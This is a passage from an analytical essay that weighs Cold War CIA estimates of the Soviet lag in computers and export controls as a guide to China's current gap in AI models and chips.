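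But the estimators also found that Soviet designers got computer technology into deployed weapons an average of six years faster than American designers did. Decisions by the Politburo, the party's top leadership, had the force of law, so weapons projects did not need to secure funding again every year. Designers settled on the technology early and improved the weapon later, usually fielding a new or modernised version every five to 10 years.

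The Soviet lag in deployed weapons could be much smaller than the lag in available technology. If the technology was five to 15 years behind but reached the troops six years sooner, the computers in deployed Soviet weapons were somewhere between one year ahead of the American ones and nine years behind. This arithmetic is crude, since the six years is an average, and the estimators claimed only that faster deployment partly offset the lag.

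The CIA's 1985 computer team had another reason to doubt that the lag had mattered much. Soviet designers tended to avoid the complicated multipurpose weapons that Americans liked, and the team thought this conservative approach had probably not strained Soviet computers in the past. That fits with the team's view that priority users were getting enough mainframes, and with the practice of putting three computers on a missile in case one failed. The team thought this might be changing, because Soviet weapons would need more advanced technology to compete.

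In 1984 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, tried to explain why the lag in chips had not critically hindered Soviet missiles and space missions. According to a reader's summary in Slashdot's *Looking Back at 1984 Report On "Radical Computing"*, they speculated that Soviet scientists had made breakthroughs in unusual kinds of computing, such as residue arithmetic, which represents a large number as several small remainders. The CIA had a simpler and more likely explanation, that designers who know their computers are weak can choose weapons that need less computing.

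The 1986 supercomputing analysts saw a more serious problem for Soviet weapons designers. Without machines that could simulate a weapon properly, designers had to run more tests, employ bigger teams, take longer and spend more, and the weapon sometimes performed worse anyway. Nuclear and aerodynamic work suffered most. The designers had made these trade-offs successfully for reentry vehicles, the part of a missile that carries the warhead back through the atmosphere, but the shortage of such machines had severely hindered them in some other fields.

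These views can be reconciled, because a shortage of computing could make a weapon more expensive without making it worse, and the Soviet Union was willing to pay. The 1983 estimators thought it had recently been spending about twice as much as the United States on military research and development. They didn't say how much of this spending went toward making up for poor computers, so the cost of the lag remains unknown.

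For some weapons, though, no amount of testing could replace computing. A space-based missile defence has to track many objects and direct weapons at them within minutes. A CIA memo of November 1986 on the Pentagon's annual comparison of 20 technologies expressed doubt that the Soviet Union could compete in supporting such a programme, even with strong research on directed-energy weapons. The conference experts had a similar worry about "smart" conventional weapons and battle management. The lag was probably tolerable for existing Soviet weapons but much more serious for the ones both sides were planning.

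### The forecasts and the Elbrus-3

Western researchers were able to check some of this around 1991, when Soviet designers became much easier to talk to. In his doctoral dissertation, *Soviet Advanced Technology*, Wolcott (1993) thanked 27 scientists and engineers for their help. They included Boris Babayan and Vsevolod Burtsev, two of the main designers of the Elbrus family, and G. G. Ryabov, who directed the institute that developed it.

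In its 1986 key judgments, the CIA named only the Elbrus-3 as a possible Soviet supercomputer, but Wolcott showed that Soviet engineers were pursuing several high-performance designs, including the Elektronika SSBIS, nicknamed the "Red Cray". Wolcott compared the first two Elbrus computers with the Burroughs machines that the CIA and Goodman had already said they were modeled on. He compared the Elbrus-3 with Western computers that used very long instruction words, in which one instruction directs several parts of the processor at once. An analyst matching delivery dates would therefore have had to change the American counterpart partway through the Elbrus family.

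CIA analysts wrote in 1986 that the Elbrus-3 could be in production by the early 1990s, but noted that development had barely begun. Ryabov hoped for a prototype in 1990 and series production by 1995. The machine was supposed to have 16 processors and run a billion instructions per second, eight times the peak of the Elbrus-2. It never went into series production. To that extent the CIA's doubts about Soviet supercomputing were justified, although the state that funded the work had also collapsed by the early 1990s. One Soviet engineer told Wolcott in 1991 that everything had become more difficult, but that it had not been easy before either.

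The longer forecasts are also hard to score because the Soviet Union no longer existed by 1995. The 1983 estimators expected the overall gap in military technology to narrow, while the 1985 computer team expected the computer gap to widen. Experts at the 1986 conference expected the Soviet Union to be five to 10 years behind in information technologies in 1995, much as before. They had also concluded that the country would not replace party rule with a more pluralistic system.

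## Whether the Soviet lag is a guide to China's gap in AI and chips

The United States now restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making machinery to China, and both supporters and critics of the policy cite the Soviet precedent. Its usefulness as a guide depends first on how much of the Soviet lag came from export controls. If they caused most of it, similar controls might hold China back too, but if the main cause was central planning, China could face the same controls without falling as far behind.

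### What CoCom contributed

Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, concluded that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", though they did not think it was airtight. Of its 17 members, only the United States controlled re-exports, and smugglers got semiconductor technology to the Soviet Union in the late 1970s and VAX computers in 1983. Later in the article, they called the results mixed. They did not estimate what the lag would have been without CoCom. They seem to have concluded that CoCom worked because the Soviet Union stayed behind while the controls were in force, but it might have stayed behind anyway.

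*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) puts more weight on how much technology got past the controls, but it also reports some large estimates of what the controls were worth. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The department later studied documents from a KGB source code-named Farewell and calculated that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. If so, those acquisitions gained the Soviet Union about six years, and tighter controls would have helped the United States a lot.

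Both figures come from a department that favoured strict controls, and the second is hard to reconcile with the CIA's. Judging by delivery dates, the Soviet K580 microprocessor of 1978 was only four years behind Intel's 1974 original, or five by the CIA's dating. Either the American lead was already well below 10 years by then, or the department measured it differently. Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* describes a 1986 CIA report that put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind, not four to six. The CIA's analysts thought that imports of Western technology had narrowed the gap. They mostly blamed Soviet production and management for what remained, and considered export controls only "possibly" a factor.

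Those two findings seem to conflict. If imports narrowed the gap, stopping more of them should have widened it. The analysts may have meant that the controls leaked too much to make a difference, not that Western technology was useless to Soviet factories. The leaks were large. In a September 1985 report filed with the *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, the CIA counted more than 2,500 pieces of Western microelectronics manufacturing equipment in Soviet hands.

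Merton, an American diplomat, found little hard evidence on whether export controls had worked. He cited James Noren, a CIA economist, who recalled that the agency had been "consistently bearish" on them. American officials often failed to persuade other countries to go along with the controls, and the Soviets could usually find a substitute within the bloc. Merton thought the best indirect evidence that the controls worked was how hard the Soviet Union lobbied against them. That lobbying shows the controls were a nuisance, but not how many years they added to the Soviet lag.

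Détente is the nearest thing to an experiment on the effect of export controls. The United States eased its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, and Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, pointed out that the gap did not close in between. They concluded that Soviet problems with absorbing technology mattered more than American policy. But the experiment is rough because the easing was only partial. American computing was also improving quickly, so a Soviet Union that stayed seven or eight years behind in mainframes was advancing at about the same speed, and the easing may have helped it keep up.

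The Asia Times took the opposing view, blaming the controls of the 1980s for the failure of Russian microelectronics, including the present troubles of Zelenograd, the country's chip-making centre. But the state that had funded Zelenograd also collapsed, and it is difficult to separate the effects of the collapse from those of the controls. The evidence as a whole fits a modest effect from the controls, which perhaps added a few years in electronics to a lag that the Soviet Union would have had anyway.

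### A memory factory and a supercomputer

CIA findings about one factory show what Western technology could and could not do for the Soviet Union. The Soviets bought a complete Japanese plant for making plated-wire memory, which stores bits in a magnetic film on wires, along with enough documentation to build duplicates. The Japanese handed over the plant, in Yerevan, in December 1976, the same year their company stopped making the product. CIA analysts wrote in 1985 that the plant was rated to produce 120 million bits a year, more than the plants in Japan could make. In its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, under 5 percent of its rated output for that period. The analysts blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

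This is only one case, and new factories often start slowly. But the plant could not get decent metal even though nobody had withheld anything. CIA economists had been too pessimistic about Western help before. In their 1971 memorandum, they thought the Soviet Union might be able to copy a 1964 American machine by 1975 with Western equipment and know-how. Ryads equivalent to IBM's machines of 1964–65 reached their first customers in about 1972.

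The second finding favours the controls. The May 1986 judgments in Smith's collection estimate that unrestricted access to Western supercomputer technology might halve Soviet development time. The same analysts expected top Soviet institutes to need 10 to 15 years to match the American laboratories of 1986. If the halving applies to that period, access would have saved five to seven and a half years. The analysts did not explain the factor of two, and they qualified it with "perhaps", which suggests a guess. They also expected the controls to become ineffective, because in 10 to 15 years a desktop computer as powerful as a 1986 supercomputer might cost less than $10,000, and it would be virtually impossible to keep such machines out of the Soviet Union.

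The two findings are compatible. A Soviet memory factory needed good materials every day from suppliers who had little reason to provide them. A handful of supercomputers could have gone to weapons designers, who had priority for parts and staff. Export controls probably mattered most where a few foreign machines could serve a few privileged users. Training advanced AI partly fits that description, because a small number of laboratories do most of it, but each needs thousands of chips.

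Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia's AI chips in overseas data centres without importing them, but since November 2026 an American rule has required licences for many of those chips. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). This estimate is the same factor of two as the CIA's, and is about as well documented.

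### China's gap in models and chips

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The best ones are Chinese, while the best American models are closed, so the gap between open and closed models has become a common proxy for the gap between the two countries. The proxy is imperfect because American open-weight models also trail the closed leaders, for reasons unrelated to China's abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) found that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, while the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three.

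Other estimates use different tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many results into one index. It also published an estimate for cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). A post on the LessWrong forum, *How far behind are open models?*, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Technology and yardstick | Lag | Source |
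|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, Artificial Analysis scores, December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, Epoch's index, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch's cybersecurity report |
| Open models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

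The chip gap is much longer. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. (Smaller numbers mean newer generations of manufacturing.) Phones with 7-nanometre chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had gone on sale in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind by release date. Lind and Mastanduno reported that SMIC had since reached 5 nanometres while TSMC was at 3, and that SMIC was making Huawei's Ascend 910b, an AI chip, at 7. SMIC also got far fewer usable chips from its production lines.

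Performance figures for Chinese data centres don't necessarily show how good Chinese chips are, because many of the chips in them are American. One expert whom Lind and Mastanduno quoted thought that a Chinese firm might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800s, a weaker version for the Chinese market, to do the work of 1,000 H100s. That ratio measures the effect of the restrictions, not the quality of Chinese chips. Galeev and Sastry noted that TSMC may have made millions of restricted AI chips for Huawei, so a count of Huawei's chips could greatly overstate what Chinese factories can produce. Chinese firms ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia chips for 2023–24, and journalists have since reported about $1 billion worth of smuggled ones, which suggests that Chinese factories were not making enough.

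### The same method, with the same faults

The estimates for AI models also come from matching dates, but they use test scores instead of trade catalogues. *How far behind is open-source AI?* pairs each leading open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score. GLM-5.2, for example, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months.

The choice of models to compare matters as much as the choice of chips did for Soviet microprocessors, and can put the same release anywhere from two to nine months behind. The same site puts DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, only 2.2 months behind Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. In the comments on *How far behind are open models?*, a reader compared the same model with one group of American models and got five months, then with two earlier ones and got eight or nine. The reply accepted both figures and conceded that some of the thresholds "may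 be judgement calls".

Sources disagree even on whether the gap has grown or shrunk since early 2025. The LessWrong post found that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. On the Artificial Analysis scores, it was widest in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and has shrunk since. The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on questions their developers could prepare for, which is somewhat similar to how Ryad computers looked better in sales material than in use.

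Date matching also ignores anything that no open model has matched yet, just as it ignored the Cray-1. This may matter, since Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, described open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" while closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. The comparisons also cover only released models, so they miss whatever American laboratories are using internally.

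Measured in doublings, China's three-month lag in AI is much smaller than the Soviet lag of seven or eight years, even though AI is moving faster than mainframes did. If computing power doubled every two years, a lag of seven and a half years was 3.75 doublings. For three months to represent as many, AI would have to double in capability about every 24 days.

Counting product generations gives a different answer. IBM's System/360 and System/370 were about six years apart, so the Ryads trailed by a little more than one generation. In one estimate, Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at three months, or about 7 points on the index. That is similar to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, which is also roughly one generation. Companies decide for themselves what to call a new generation, so this measure is also imprecise, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the unit. If progress speeds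 up, the difference in what the models can do will grow even if the lag stays at three months.

A model that lags can still be capable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an October 2026 finding that GLM 5.3 turned fixes for security holes in the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes.

### Why models are closer than chips

CIA analysts explained in 1985 why software was harder to control than hardware. A team of Soviet engineers who had a Western microprocessor would need one to four years to work out its design and reproduce it, but even a novice who had one copy of a program could start copying it immediately.

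An AI model is software, but American companies keep the parameters of their best models secret, so a Chinese laboratory usually cannot copy the file. It can still read published research and train its own model on a closed model's answers, which is called distillation. Know-how of this sort also helped the Soviet bloc. According to a CIA paper on the Ryads, IBM's technical documents, some public and some proprietary, had been more useful to the designers than studying IBM's machines.

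The other reason the gap in models is short is that a laboratory can use a chip without knowing how to make one. Chinese companies have bought, rented and smuggled American chips, and have linked thousands of the weaker legal ones together, which uses more energy and is less efficient. DeepSeek trained R1 on fewer and less advanced chips than its American rivals used, and got comparable performance. But SMIC has to make chips, and it cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto silicon. Huawei is trying to build such machines at a research centre with about 30,000 employees. The gap in models could lengthen if Chinese laboratories lose access to American hardware.

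In 1985 the CIA still put the Soviet software lag at five to 10 years, longer than the lag in microprocessors, even though software was easy to copy. The Soviet bloc seemed to be using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978, except MVS, a major operating system. Copying had supplied plenty of old programs but had not made Soviet programmers much better at writing new ones. They were poorly paid and had bad tools. The Soviet case suggests that Chinese laboratories would stay behind if they only copied, but DeepSeek's work with weaker chips suggests that they do more than copy.

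### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Chinese chip designers depend on foreign technology much as the Ryad's designers did. The CIA had warned that copying IBM would commit the bloc to staying compatible with IBM's designs. According to interviews cited by Lind and Mastanduno, students at Tsinghua University's school of integrated circuits get American design software through back channels or special licences and send their advanced designs to TSMC for manufacture.

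Scarce hardware can also go to the wrong users. Galeev and Sastry found in Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all try to get the same IBM computer, often bidding against one another. They saw a parallel in China, where companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently. China's central government at least has a policy of coordinating the provinces, which might reduce the waste.

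The differences are larger, and most favour China. Soviet computer makers had captive customers at home and almost none in the West. Galeev and Sastry wrote that Soviet-made computers were rarely exported even within the bloc, though this may be an exaggeration, since Ryad sites often mixed equipment from several countries. Chinese companies compete for customers everywhere, including in America. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees complained that US firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The Record's report, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users.

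China can also recruit people who know how the best equipment works. The Soviet Union had a few, such as the engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, who had come from the United States. Huawei has hired many former employees of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and of its American competitors.

Levin and colleagues agreed that Chinese firms absorbed foreign technology better than Soviet ones had, but thought that similar organisational problems still held back innovation. They were writing in April 2023, before Huawei's phone with a 7-nanometre chip and DeepSeek's R1, which are both evidence against their view. Lind and Mastanduno also pointed to industries where China had absorbed foreign technology and then taken the lead. China now supplies about 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and the same share of its solar cell exports.

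Finally, China can retaliate against export controls. Trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than about 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It also supplies most of the world's critical minerals. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip and of chip-design software. By August it was allowing both again, reportedly because China had agreed to relax its own controls on minerals.
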